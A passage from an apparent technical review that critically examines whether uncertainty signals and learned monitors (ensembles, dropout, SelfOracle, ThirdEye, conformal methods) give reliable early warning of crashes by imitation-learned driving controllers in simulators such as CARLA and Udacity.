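where $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive (at most 1 per step), $\hat\pi$ the imitator and $\pi^*$ the expert. A controller that steers five times a second takes 300 steps in a minute. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, independent errors would add up to 0.3 per minute, while the worst-case bound is 90.

Ross and colleagues also saw errors compound in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, where the kart could fall off the track. They trained a simple controller to imitate a human's steering. Adding more human laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. They fixed this with a method called DAgger, in which the controller drives, the human supplies the correct steering for the positions it reaches, and the controller is retrained on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell.

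DAgger works because it makes off-centre positions familiar. If the controller errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the positions it reaches itself, and the expert could always recover from a single error at an extra cost of at most $u$, the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows much more slowly. PilotNet's shifted and rotated training images serve a similar purpose. Uncertainty-based warnings should be best at catching drift into unfamiliar positions, but good training removes much of that drift, so the remaining failures are presumably harder to catch.

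For continuous outputs such as a steering angle, errors can compound even faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. The result applies to smooth imitators that always give the same output for the same input, which is a fair description of PilotNet. In the paper's simulations, diffusion-based imitators did better, and executing four or eight planned actions at a time helped further. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also avoid the problem. These results concern worst cases in constructed systems rather than cars, but they suggest that the compounding premise fits early steering networks better than current diffusion planners.

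One failure of PlanT 2.0 illustrates nearly the whole argument, in which a small deviation leads to an unfamiliar scene, then to a serious error and a crash. In a CARLA scenario, a parked car is triggered to pull out in front of the planner's car at a moment that depends on the planner's speed. PlanT 2.0 had learned to recognise the arrangement of parked cars and brake early. Braking early delayed the trigger, so its car got within 6 metres of the other car while that car was still parked, a situation absent from the training data. PlanT 2.0 then planned to drive on at 36 km/h, and the cars collided. Whether uncertainty rose before the crash is unknown, and the delayed trigger is a quirk of CARLA.

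Whether an error becomes an infraction depends mostly on how much room the car has. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with its heading one degree off drifts sideways by 26 centimetres a second. If it is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, it reaches the lane marking after 3.4 seconds. With an obstacle 20 centimetres from its side, it collides after 0.8 seconds. PDM-Lite passes obstacles very closely, and Gerstenecker and colleagues found that their planner sometimes grazed them, usually by returning to its lane too early. An error that small can cause a collision without compounding, and it may be no larger than the ordinary disagreement between copies of a network on an empty road.

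### Four combinations of confidence and safety

Because any of the four premises can fail, high uncertainty and danger come apart in both directions.

| | Heading for an infraction | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertain** | The network wavers between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, and steers down the middle | The network wavers in the same way, but picks one side |
| **Confident** | The network completes an overtaking manoeuvre into oncoming traffic | The network follows an ordinary lane |

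The two obstacle cases can have the same uncertainty. As Michelmore and colleagues point out, a controller that averages its sampled steering angles hits the obstacle. A controller that takes the most frequent angle goes round it, provided it doesn't switch sides from one frame to the next. An alarm based on uncertainty would be correct for the first car but false for the second, because the uncertainty measure doesn't reflect how the controller chooses an angle from the samples.

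The overtaking example describes a real failure of PlanT 2.0. The model's training data contain only successful drives by PDM-Lite, which passes an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear. A car that has begun to turn therefore always has a clear road in the data, and PlanT 2.0 learned to rely on this shortcut. Gerstenecker and colleagues manually rotated the car in four scenarios where oncoming traffic blocked the way. At 10 to 15 degrees of rotation, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving despite the traffic.

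More recordings of the same kind would only make a network more confident in this rule. Because nothing in the data contradicts it, the members of an ensemble are unlikely to disagree. The same mechanism can also produce excessive caution. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes cars that stop at a red light and then struggle to start again, because a stationary car in the training data nearly always stays stationary. Learned rules like these are probably the most serious objection to using uncertainty as a general warning signal, since they cause confident errors in scenes that look normal.

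Confident and safe driving makes up most of any journey, so false alarms during it determine how annoying the warning system is. Michelmore and colleagues found that their system never asked the driver to take over in the scenario their network had trained on. That is the right behaviour, but one scenario is a very small sample of normal driving.

### Why disagreement does not measure harm

Disagreement describes the proposed actions, while harm depends on what those actions would do in the scene. If $p(a)$ is the probability that the controller gives to action $a$, and $h(a,s)$ is the harm that the action would cause in scene $s$, then

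$$\text{expected harm}=\sum_a p(a)\,h(a,s)$$

Variance, entropy and mutual information use only the probabilities. The term $h(a,s)$ appears in none of them.

Suppose again that half of a controller's sampled plans stop and half continue at 8 metres per second, which gives a variance of 16. Half the plans hit someone if a pedestrian is on the crossing and none do if it is empty, but the variance is the same in both cases. If every plan continues at 8 metres per second while the pedestrian is there, the variance is zero and the collision is certain. Uncertainty can therefore predict harm only if networks tend to disagree more in dangerous places, which could well be true of one controller and false of another.

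### Hazards that come from other road users

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. As Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, the car's planned path is safe if the pedestrian waits and unsafe if the pedestrian steps out. Until the pedestrian's posture changes, the images can be the same in both cases, and then no signal computed from them can tell the cases apart. If the pedestrian steps out one second before impact, a useful two-second warning is impossible. If a van hides the pedestrian, the images contain even less information about what will happen.

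A well-trained network might show some aleatoric uncertainty for every pedestrian at the kerb. If one in a thousand steps into the road, raising an alarm for each pedestrian would produce 999 false alarms for every correct one.

In other cases the evidence is visible but the controller gives it too little weight. *CausalVAD* (2026) describes an "inertia bias" in which planners predict that a neighbouring car will go straight even after it has begun to cut in, because vehicles on straight lanes nearly always go straight in the training data. The plan may then stay steady during the second or so when a warning would have helped. A related problem is that some models detect a hazard but still fail to brake.

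### A statistical bound on safe driving

Uncertainty estimates come with no guarantees by themselves, so some researchers have added formal ones. Even rigorous guarantees can cover less than they seem to.

Michelmore and colleagues estimate the probability that a controller drives safely in a given scenario. Their controllers are Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Nobody can compute these distributions exactly, so they compared three approximations: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws many sets of weights and becomes exact given unlimited samples. Variational inference approximates each weight's distribution with a bell curve.

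They define *probabilistic safety* as the chance that the car stays inside a safe region at every step of a fixed period. To estimate it, they run the scenario $n$ times in CARLA and count the safe runs. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, gives the number of runs needed:

$$n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

Here $\theta$ is the margin of error and $\gamma$ is the chance that the estimate is off by more than $\theta$. For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 runs are enough. The bound needs no assumption about how the network works, so it applies to any controller, Bayesian or not.

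In the roundabout test, the car started about 10 metres from the entrance and had to take the first exit. All training data came from clear weather at noon.

| Approximation | Estimated probability of safe driving (±0.05) |
|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, all weather | 0.77 |
| Variational inference, all weather | 0.91 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, without rain | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, with rain | 0.58 |

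Monte Carlo dropout had a perfect score in the weather it was trained in. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, in theory the most faithful approximation, drove worse than variational inference because its outputs varied so widely that more runs left the safe region. Such wide variation may still help a warning system.

The second test placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead of the car and used uncertainty as an alarm. *Decision confidence* is the share of sampled networks whose steering falls close to the chosen angle. Below 0.7, the car slowed and alerted the operator, and below 0.6, it braked and handed over control. If confidence was adequate but mutual information exceeded 0.45, the car only slowed. In unfamiliar conditions, the system raised the probability of safety from 0.00 to 0.90. This is a large effect, but the procedure sets the thresholds based on how uncertainty behaves in earlier runs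 of the scenario. A car that always stopped would also avoid a stationary obstacle, and the familiar scenario, where the car never stopped for help, only partly rules out that explanation.

The guarantee assumes that the simulated runs follow the same distribution as the drives of interest. A perfect score at noon was correct, for example, but it didn't predict performance in rain. The combined score also depends on the mix of weather. It could have fallen from 0.87 to 0.58 because a third of the runs were rainy and nearly all of those failed. If so, the same controller would score about 0.78 in a place where it rains a tenth of the time.

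The margin is also wide. An estimate of 0.91 with a margin of 0.05 guarantees only that the true figure lies between 0.86 and 0.96, so between one in 25 and one in seven roundabouts could go wrong. Narrowing the margin to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million runs of every scenario. That is feasible only in simulation, so the guarantee would depend on the simulator being accurate.

### Calibrated chances of staying safe

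Probabilistic safety is one number for a whole scenario, but a driver would rather know the chance of trouble in the next few seconds. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) predicts that chance from recent camera images. Its method is a failure predictor trained on labelled safe and unsafe outcomes, not an uncertainty signal.

The tests covered three systems: a simulated racing car that should stay on the track, a simulated pole that should stay upright on a moving cart, and a donkey car, a small physical vehicle that should stay in the right-hand lane. Some predictors estimate safety directly from images, while others first forecast how the scene will develop and then estimate safety from that forecast.

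Yes-or-no predictions got worse further ahead. For the racing car, the best predictor wrongly called 18% of unsafe situations safe at 60 frames ahead and 36% at 180. (The paper calls these false positives, since it counts "safe" as the positive answer. For a warning system they are missed failures.)

Predicted probabilities were more reliable. A predictor is *calibrated* if, among all the moments it rates 90% safe, about 90% turn out safe. Networks are often overconfident, so Mao and colleagues use separate data to adjust the networks' scores. This reduced the average gap between predicted and actual chances from 0.139 to 0.009 for one racing-car predictor at 180 frames, and from 0.280 to 0.075 for the same type of predictor on the donkey car at 90 frames. Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful, though. If the car is safe 95% of the time, a predictor that gives 95% for every frame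 is perfectly calibrated but never warns of danger.

They then put error bounds on the probabilities with *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to limit future ones:

1. Sort the predictions on validation data by predicted chance and divide them into equal-sized bins.
2. Draw many random samples from each bin, and in each sample compare the average prediction with the share of cases that stayed safe.
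3. Rank these gaps and take a value that about 95% of them do not exceed.
4. Report each new prediction plus or minus the value for its bin.

The average bound was 0.09 for the racing car, 0.04 for the pole and 0.06 for the donkey car. On test data, the bounds contained the actual error in 96.2%, 96.1% and 98.5% of cases, against a target of 95%. With the average donkey-car bound, a prediction of 90% becomes a range of roughly 84% to 96%.

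That range describes the average of a bin, so it may not hold for a particular moment. Suppose nine moments in a bin are on straights, where the car will certainly stay in lane, and the tenth is at a corner, where it will certainly leave. The bin is 90% safe and the bound is correct, but it makes the corner look much safer than it is.

The guarantee also requires independent drives from the same distribution as the validation data. Mao and colleagues tested their system's network for judging whether an image is safe on distorted images from their own forecasts. For the racing car, the share of unsafe images that the network called safe rose from 0.4% to 53%. Adjusting the network to each image as it arrived reduced this to 7%. The width for each bin is fixed in advance, so the range widens only if the score moves into a bin with a larger bound. Mao and colleagues expect a truly unfamiliar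 drive to produce wider ranges and so alert the controller, but this depends on the same doubtful premise that networks become less sure when the input is unfamiliar.

### Guarantees about missed collisions

A bound on missed collisions is closer to what a warning system needs. Marques and colleagues aim to flag at least 90% of planned paths that would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds. Their monitor draws the planned path on the camera image and gives the result to a general model trained on images and text. It sets the alarm threshold using only past collision cases, so that the far more numerous safe cases cannot affect it.

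The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the next collision case is equally likely to rank anywhere among past ones. If this holds, a threshold that catches 90% of past cases should catch about 90% of new ones however poor the model is, though a poor model will produce more false alarms.

On CARLA scenarios held out from calibration, the monitor flagged 89.6% of collision paths with one model and 88.4% with another. Without calibration, it flagged 4.6% and 39.1%. But the calibrated monitor also flagged 51.8% and 44.5% of safe frames. About one frame in six preceded a collision in this test, and only a quarter of the alarms with the first model were correct. If one frame in a hundred preceded a collision and the monitor flagged frames at the same rates, fewer than 2% of those alarms would be correct.

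A simpler version of the monitor shows that the assumption is fragile. With one threshold for all scenes, it had the same nominal 90% guarantee but caught only 77.5% and 80.5% of collision paths. The full method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current scene, which seems to have made up the shortfall. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability may not hold in their tests and that the results are sensitive to the method's settings. The 89.6% is therefore a good test result, but it doesn't prove that the guarantee held.

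Even a valid guarantee would hold only on average across scenes. The tests covered walls, hard-braking vehicles and pedestrians on the road. With equal numbers of each, a monitor could catch every wall and every braking vehicle, miss three pedestrians in ten, and still catch 90% overall. A guarantee for each individual scene is impossible with finite data without assumptions about how the data arise.

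Acting on the alarm can break exchangeability, just as new weather or a new town can. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study this problem for vehicles and other agents that react to one another. If a car responds to its uncertainty by leaving larger gaps, for example, other drivers may move into them, and the car then meets situations that were rare in the calibration data. Binny and Dixit recalibrate on drives with the cautious controller, deploy the result and repeat. They prove that this process converges if each round changes behaviour less than the one before. In simulations with two or three agents, it improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. Most monitoring studies calibrate on drives in which the car does not act on the alarm, so their guarantees do not automatically extend to a car that brakes when the alarm sounds.

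## Crash tests of simple steering networks

Small steering networks take little compute to train and often crash the car, so researchers used them in early tests of whether uncertainty can warn of a crash. Uncertainty usually rose before the car left the road, and deep ensembles gave far fewer false alarms than Monte Carlo dropout. However, the highest scores are less impressive than they look, because many come from runs in snow, fog or darkness, where a monitor that only detected bad weather would also have scored well.

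### Mutual information before crashes at 15 mph

The 2018 experiment by Michelmore and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. They trained two PilotNet-style networks on about 24,500 images from the Udacity simulator, one to output a steering angle (regression) and the other to choose among 200 steering classes (classification). Both steered jerkily at about 15 mph (6.7 m/s). The regression network crashed about twice per lap and the classification network at most once. The paper describes no changes of weather, so the crashes seem to have happened in familiar conditions.

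The first test used 200 images, each with a straight line drawn in the direction of the network's steering to cover about three seconds of travel. An image was labelled unsafe if the line ended off the road. Variance from the regression network separated unsafe from safe images with a ROC-AUC of 0.64, not much better than chance. Mutual information from the classification network reached 0.77 and, at the chosen threshold, flagged 81% of unsafe images and 28% of safe ones.

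The gap between 0.64 and 0.77 is hard to interpret because the two figures come from different networks and different measures. The sample is also small. If 50 of the 200 images were unsafe, for example, the margin of error on 0.77 would be about 0.08. On bends, the straight line can be off the road 20 metres ahead even when the steering is correct, because the car will keep turning. Some of the "unsafe" images may therefore just show bends.

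The crash test avoids hand labels. Michelmore and colleagues let the car drive until it crashed, looked up the uncertainty one to six seconds earlier, and compared it with the uncertainty before moments of normal driving. Mutual information was again the best measure. It worked best three seconds ahead, which is where the 73% hit rate and 28% false-positive rate discussed earlier come from. The three-second interval, like the threshold, came from these same results, so performance on new crashes would probably be somewhat worse. The paper doesn't give the total number of crashes, which makes it impossible to put a margin of error on the 73%. It does give timings for the first five:

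| Crash | Mutual information first crossed the threshold | Clearest peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 s before | 3.0 s before |
| 2 | 7.5 s before | 5.2 s before |
| 3 | 7.0 s before | 2.7 s before |
| 4 | 6.5 s before | 1.2 s before |
| 5 | 6.7 s before | 4.5 s before |

The threshold crossings in the middle column, about seven seconds before the crashes, may be ordinary false alarms, because a signal that is above its threshold in 28% of safe moments will often cross it during any seven seconds of driving. The peaks are more closely tied to the crashes, but they occur anywhere from about one to five seconds ahead, and a monitor cannot identify a peak until the signal has started to fall.

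Some false alarms may come from the way the network represents steering. All three classification measures treat the 200 classes as unrelated categories, but neighbouring classes differ by only a quarter of a degree. A split between 2 and 2.25 degrees therefore counts as much as a split between full left and full right. Michelmore and colleagues set the variation ratio threshold at 0.75, which is reached when no class is predicted in more than a quarter of the passes. Passes spread evenly over four neighbouring classes would reach it, even though they all agree to within one degree.

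### A combined score in an unfamiliar town

Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, studied town driving in CARLA instead of the Udacity track. Their controller took a camera image, the car's speed and a route command (follow the road, turn left, turn right or go straight), and set the steering and throttle. They trained it on two hours of human driving in one CARLA town and tested it in another, in both familiar and unfamiliar weather. They counted three kinds of infraction: collisions, crossing into the opposite lane and driving onto the kerb. Their main aim was to decide when a human should take over while they collected new training data.

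For every frame, they ran the network 20 times with dropout switched on and sorted the 20 steering values into bins. Let $p_k(c)$ be the share of values in bin $c$ at time step $k$. The score has four ingredients:

- *Entropy*, $H$, calculated from these shares.
- *Variation ratio*, $VR$, the share of values outside the fullest bin.
- *Temporal divergence*, $TD=\sum_c p_k(c)\log\frac{p_k(c)}{p_{k-1}(c)}$, which measures how much the distribution has changed since the previous step.
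- *Distance from the mode*, $SD$, the average distance between the 20 values and the fullest bin. The paper calls this a standard deviation, but its formula averages plain distances.

They combine as

$$U=\big(TD\times H\times VR+\lambda\,SD\big)^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that brings the terms to a similar size. Cui and colleagues calculate $U$ separately for steering and throttle, then add the steering score to 0.6 times the throttle score.

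Suppose that at the previous step 18 steering values fell in one bin and 2 in the next, and the split is now 12 and 8. The entropy is 0.67, the variation ratio 0.4 and the temporal divergence 0.31, so their product is 0.084. If the previous split had also been 12 and 8, the temporal divergence and the product would both be zero.

Cui and colleagues multiply the three terms because each was noisy alone. The product is large only when the steering values are spread out and have just changed. But a controller that stays evenly split between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right produces almost no temporal divergence, so only the distance term indicates a problem.

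They also say that squaring the score reduces noise and helps balance hits against false alarms. But squaring a score that is never negative cannot change how the frames rank, so it doesn't affect the ROC curve for steering alone. It matters only when the steering and throttle scores are added or scores from several frames are summed.

Cui and colleagues scored the alarms using warning windows of 3, 5 and 10 time steps, which they call buffers. Their computer processed only about three steps per second while also running CARLA, so the buffers last roughly 1, 1.7 and 3.3 seconds. The combined score had a larger area under the ROC curve than the distance term for steering or throttle alone. The curves differed between route commands, so a threshold that works for following the road may not work for turning.

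A related problem is that, in ordinary driving, turning affected the score several times as much as an unfamiliar town or unfamiliar weather did. Averaged over five combinations of town, weather and traffic, the median score was 0.73 for following the road, 0.74 for going straight, 0.84 for left turns and 0.89 for right turns. The unfamiliar town raised the average only from 0.79 to 0.82, and unfamiliar weather had a similarly small effect. If the controller also fails most often at junctions, which seems likely, a score that mainly detects turns would predict infractions better than chance. The separate ROC curves for each command are therefore a fairer test than the overall curves.

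The paper's abstract claims that the method can "reliably predict infractions". According to a footnote, the test set focuses on cases where the controller performed poorly, with at least one infraction across trials. Infractions are therefore more common than in ordinary driving, which would inflate precision. The selection could either raise or lower the ROC curve. Safe frames on a difficult route may look more like the moments before an infraction than safe frames on an easy road do, which would have made the task harder. But a working monitor would spend most of its time on roads that the controller handles well, and the test largely leaves these out. Cui and colleagues also chose the 0.6 weighting by trial and don't mention using separate data for this. The experiment supports a more modest claim, that the combined score beats a simple measure of spread on routes where this controller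 performs poorly.

### SelfOracle and image reconstruction

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) checks whether the camera image looks familiar instead of measuring the driving network's uncertainty. Its tool, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learns from images of normal driving, so it should rebuild unfamiliar images badly. SelfOracle computes its score without the driving network, as the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

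Setting the threshold requires only data from normal driving. Stocco and Calzana fit a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors. They place the threshold so that a chosen share of the curve, the false-positive rate, lies above it. In one of their examples, the curve has a mean of 0.038, and the threshold is about 0.056 for a false-positive rate of 5% and about 0.065 for 1%. Grewal and colleagues later used the same procedure for uncertainty scores.

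Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle with three steering networks on three tracks at up to 30 mph. They added rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, or a combination, with the intensity rising and falling over a minute. To count as a prediction, an alarm had to sound within a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. With the 5% threshold, the best-known version of SelfOracle, which uses a variational autoencoder, predicted 77% of 526 failures. The paper's introduction reports a 1% false-alarm rate in normal conditions alongside this figure, but the results table gives 4.6% for the same setting. The stricter 1% threshold reduced false alarms in normal conditions to 0.2% and the share of failures predicted to 56%.

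During safe driving in the changed weather, the reported false-positive rate with the 5% threshold was 11.9%, and only 28% of the alarms were correct. The 11.9% appears to leave out most of the false alarms, because Stocco and Calzana count only the first in each unbroken run, assuming that it would start a recovery manoeuvre.

In the results table, the version of SelfOracle that never raised an alarm has 16,242 safe windows, while the variational autoencoder version has only 8,649. If the missing 7,593 windows are all repeated false alarms, as the exclusion rule implies, then adding them to the false alarms that were counted puts the autoencoder's score above the threshold in 53% of safe windows. An alarm that sounded at random in 53% of windows would catch about 53% of the failures. SelfOracle caught 77%, which is better than chance, but by much less than the reported false alarm rate of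 11.9% suggests. For the stricter threshold, the same calculation gives alarms in 31% of safe windows, against a recall of 56%.

On these figures, an average burst of false alarms lasted about 25 seconds, as one would expect from a monitor that reacts to weather that strengthens and fades every minute. Stocco and Calzana similarly warn that the steadily worsening weather may partly explain why SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to the failure.

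### ThirdEye and attention maps

SelfOracle misses failures by a badly trained network on a familiar road. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tries to catch them by examining which parts of the image the driving network responds to. For each pixel, it calculates how much a small change would alter the steering. It repeats this for 20 copies of the image with random noise added and averages the results into an *attention map*. In normal driving, the map is usually brightest along the edges of the lane. Before a failure, more of the bright areas may lie in the background.

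They tried three ways of turning the map into a score: its average brightness, the change in brightness since the previous frame, and the error when an autoencoder rebuilds the map. Grewal and colleagues used the change in brightness for their comparison. In the formula as the paper prints it, increases and decreases cancel out, so the score would be zero if the network's attention moved from the lane to the trees while the total brightness stayed the same.

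ThirdEye's more lasting contribution is its set of recorded failures, which Grewal and colleagues reused:

| Set | Laps | Cause of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 21 | A day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, alone or combined |
| Moderate weather | 30 | Rain, snow or fog at ten strengths, without the large changes in light |
| Faulty networks | 20 | Defects planted on purpose, such as wrong labels in the training data; the weather is sunny |

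On these laps, ThirdEye had an average F3 score of 85%, compared with 57% for SelfOracle. When Grewal and colleagues scored the two tools again on the same benchmark, ThirdEye got 66% and SelfOracle got 75%. They had replaced 15-frame windows with windows measured in seconds and given SelfOracle a stricter threshold. In extreme weather, SelfOracle's F3 score rose from 33% to 92%. ThirdEye's threshold setting was the same in both papers, so the new windows probably account for most of its drop. If choices like these can move a score by tens of points, small differences between monitors are very weak evidence that one is better than another.

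### Dropout against ensembles

Grewal and colleagues compared SelfOracle and ThirdEye with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. They trained copies of DAVE-2 on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving. They tested dropout with 5% to 35% of the units switched off and 2 to 128 passes per image. The car couldn't complete a lap with more than 40% of the units switched off. They also built ensembles of 2 to 120 networks.

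The table gives the results for the best configurations, averaged over the three sets of failures. The precision, recall and overall F3 columns also average over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead. All figures are percentages.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 | F3 at 1 s | F3 at 2 s | F3 at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37 | 92 | 76 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 36 | 88 | 74 | 81 | 74 | 67 |
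| Ensemble of 5 | 78 | 94 | 90 | 96 | 93 | 80 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79 | 96 | 92 | 96 | 94 | 85 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 99 | 84 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 75 | 89 | 75 | 61 |
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 | 69 | 66 | 62 |

Dropout missed few failures, but nearly two thirds of its alarms were false. Raising the number of passes from 32 to 128 did not help, which suggests that the problem lies in the method rather than the number of samples. Dropout's one-point lead over SelfOracle was not statistically significant. Ensembles had similar recall and much better precision, partly because they still performed well at a stricter threshold. They worked best with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, while dropout worked best at 1% and got worse at a stricter threshold.

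The advantage of 50 networks over 5 is less certain. It comes almost entirely from the extreme-weather set, where precision was 100% for the larger ensemble and 42% for the smaller one. They were nearly equal on the other two sets. Grewal and colleagues recorded only one sunny lap for each set, and they define false alarms as those raised during sunny driving, so the difference between 42% and 100% may depend on a single lap.

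In extreme weather, SelfOracle's F3 of 92% was higher than the 87% for ensembles of 5 and 10, although Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles outperformed both older tools under all conditions. With the faulty networks, SelfOracle scored only 57%, while the ensembles scored 93% or more.

Every monitor did worse at predicting failures three seconds ahead than one second ahead. Recall for the ensemble of five fell from 100% at one second to 97% at two and 84% at three, while SelfOracle's fell from 94% to 79% and then 64%. At 30 mph the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds, which Grewal and colleagues consider enough to prevent a failure. Results varied widely between the test sets. In extreme weather the ensembles caught every failure one, two and three seconds ahead. Recall for the ensemble of five fell from 100% at one second to 70% at three in moderate weather, and to 81% with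 the faulty networks.

Speed was not an obstacle for networks this small. On an ordinary processor, the ensemble of 5 took 2.5 milliseconds per image and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7. Dropout with 32 passes took 13.6 and SelfOracle took 12.8. ThirdEye was about a hundred times slower than the ensembles because calculating an attention map takes a lot of computation. These timings are a poor guide to current controllers, which are far larger than DAVE-2.

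### Uncertainty from networks that were not driving

In this comparison, one network apparently drove while others supplied the uncertainty, whereas in a real car the same network would do both. The benchmark consists of recorded laps, and Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks to measure uncertainty. They imply, but don't state, that they ran these new networks on the old recordings.

Using different networks to drive and to supply the uncertainty may not matter much for the weather sets. Both had the same basic design and learned from sunny driving, so the same images were probably difficult for both. But an ensemble that steers by its average output might fail in other places, or less often, and the recordings can't show whether it would.

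The problem is more serious for the faulty networks. Stocco and colleagues took their attention maps from the faulty networks themselves, but Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several laps without leaving the track. The uncertainty scores of Grewal and colleagues therefore measure how much healthy networks disagree about images from a badly driven car. A healthy ensemble may well disagree when the car is close to the edge of the road, because its members rarely saw that view in training. This makes the ensemble useful for detecting bad positions, but its scores don't show whether the faulty network was uncertain.

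A real ensemble trained on the same wrong labels could agree on the same mistake. Grewal and colleagues treat dropout's good results on this set as evidence that it captures a model's internal uncertainty. The results do not support that conclusion if healthy networks supplied the scores. They offer some support for a different design, in which a separate ensemble monitors a controller that someone else trained.

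### How the false alarms were counted

ThirdEye and the study by Grewal and colleagues both define false alarms as alarms during normal, sunny driving and take correct alarms from the failing laps. An alarm in fog while the car is driving safely counts as neither. Precision therefore depends on how much sunny driving the researchers recorded. In extreme weather, the ensemble of ten had a precision of 42% with one sunny lap. With ten similar laps, it would have had ten times as many false alarms and a precision of about 7%.

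The papers are not entirely consistent about which laps can produce false alarms. Both explain their lower-than-expected precision by saying it was measured in abnormal conditions, but their methods sections count false alarms only on sunny laps. The methods definition is more specific, so it is probably the right one. The perfect precision of the ensemble of 50, the best result, would be remarkable if the ensemble had raised no false alarms during safe driving in snow and darkness, but it is much easier to achieve if only sunny laps count.

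A smaller concern is that the strictness of the thresholds was chosen on the evaluation data, which probably helped dropout more than the ensembles, since the ensembles did well at every level. Both papers also describe three sunny laps for setting thresholds and mention no others for counting false alarms, so the same laps appear to have been used for both. If they were, the false-positive rate is low partly because the threshold was set to make it low on those laps.

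### Could the weather alone explain the warnings?

In extreme weather, the ensemble of 50 achieved 100% precision and recall at one, two and three seconds. A monitor that only checks whether the weather is sunny would do just as well. It would sound throughout every lap in snow, fog or darkness and stay silent in sunshine. Under the definition of false alarms in the methods sections, it would catch every weather-related failure at any distance without a false alarm. The test therefore cannot rule out that the ensemble was merely detecting the weather.

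A weather alarm would be somewhat useful, since a car never trained on snow should probably slow down in it. But the alarm wouldn't identify which moments in the snow are dangerous, and a driver who hears it throughout a snowy journey will soon ignore it.

The moderate-weather laps give somewhat better evidence. Each had one type of weather at one strength, so an alarm that responded only to weather should sound about as often three seconds before a failure as one second before. But recall for the ensemble of five rose from 70% to 100% as the failure approached, so something else must have raised the uncertainty, perhaps a difficult bend or the car's drift towards the edge. The paper does not report how often the alarm sounded during safe parts of the same laps, so it is unknown how much of the initial 70% was due to the weather.

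Weather cannot explain the results for the faulty networks, since those laps were sunny. The ensemble of five caught 81% of these failures three seconds ahead and all of them one second ahead, with no false alarms on the sunny lap. SelfOracle caught 41% and 82% at the same times. Both used the same images, so the ensemble must have picked up something that image reconstruction missed. This is probably because a small shift towards the edge of the road changes the picture only slightly but changes the correct steering a great deal. These results are the strongest evidence in these studies that ensemble disagreement gives early warning of failure in a network that only has to stay on a track.

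But the faulty networks drove very badly. By Stocco and colleagues' count, they caused about two thirds of 349 failures in 20 laps, or more than 11 per lap. (Grewal and colleagues count 265 failures across the three sets.) A car that leaves the road this often may also weave between failures, which could keep the uncertainty high for most of the lap. Frequent alarms would then catch nearly every failure without indicating when the next one was coming. The one sunny lap used to count false alarms came from a healthy network, so it can't show whether this happened. Both teams have published their data and code, so the alarms between failures could be counted on the existing laps, which would largely settle the question.

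## Urban driving in CARLA with recent models

A car in a CARLA town can fail in many more ways than a car on the Udacity track, because it has to deal with junctions, signals and other traffic, and can break a rule without drifting out of its lane. Large models that plan a path several seconds ahead have also replaced small steering networks. Few researchers have checked whether the uncertainty of these models rises before infractions. A trained failure predictor has given the strongest warnings so far, and the most direct recent test of an uncertainty signal had poor results.

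### Ensemble disagreement on unfamiliar roads

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt with ensembles. They trained controllers on demonstrations from a single CARLA town and tested them on CARNOVEL, their benchmark of situations absent from the training data, such as roundabouts, hills and turns that are not right angles.

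Their planner consists of several networks. Each network $k$ estimates how likely the expert would be to drive a plan $y$ in a scene $x$, written $q_k(y\mid x)$. The uncertainty of a plan is the variance of these estimates, on a logarithmic scale:

$$u(y)=\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

If three networks give a plan log-likelihoods of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1, the variance is below 0.01. If they give −1, −2 and −9, it is 12.7, because the third network scores the plan as very unlike what the expert would do. Here all the networks score the same plan, whereas in the ensembles of steering networks, each network produced its own output.

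Filos and colleagues define a *detection score* as the correlation between infractions and uncertainty over four-second windows. They also collected 50 crashes for each method and checked the method's signal four seconds before each crash. They conclude that the ensemble's variance was useful for detecting crashes, while the likelihood from an earlier single-network planner could not detect them, as expected from the theory of epistemic uncertainty.

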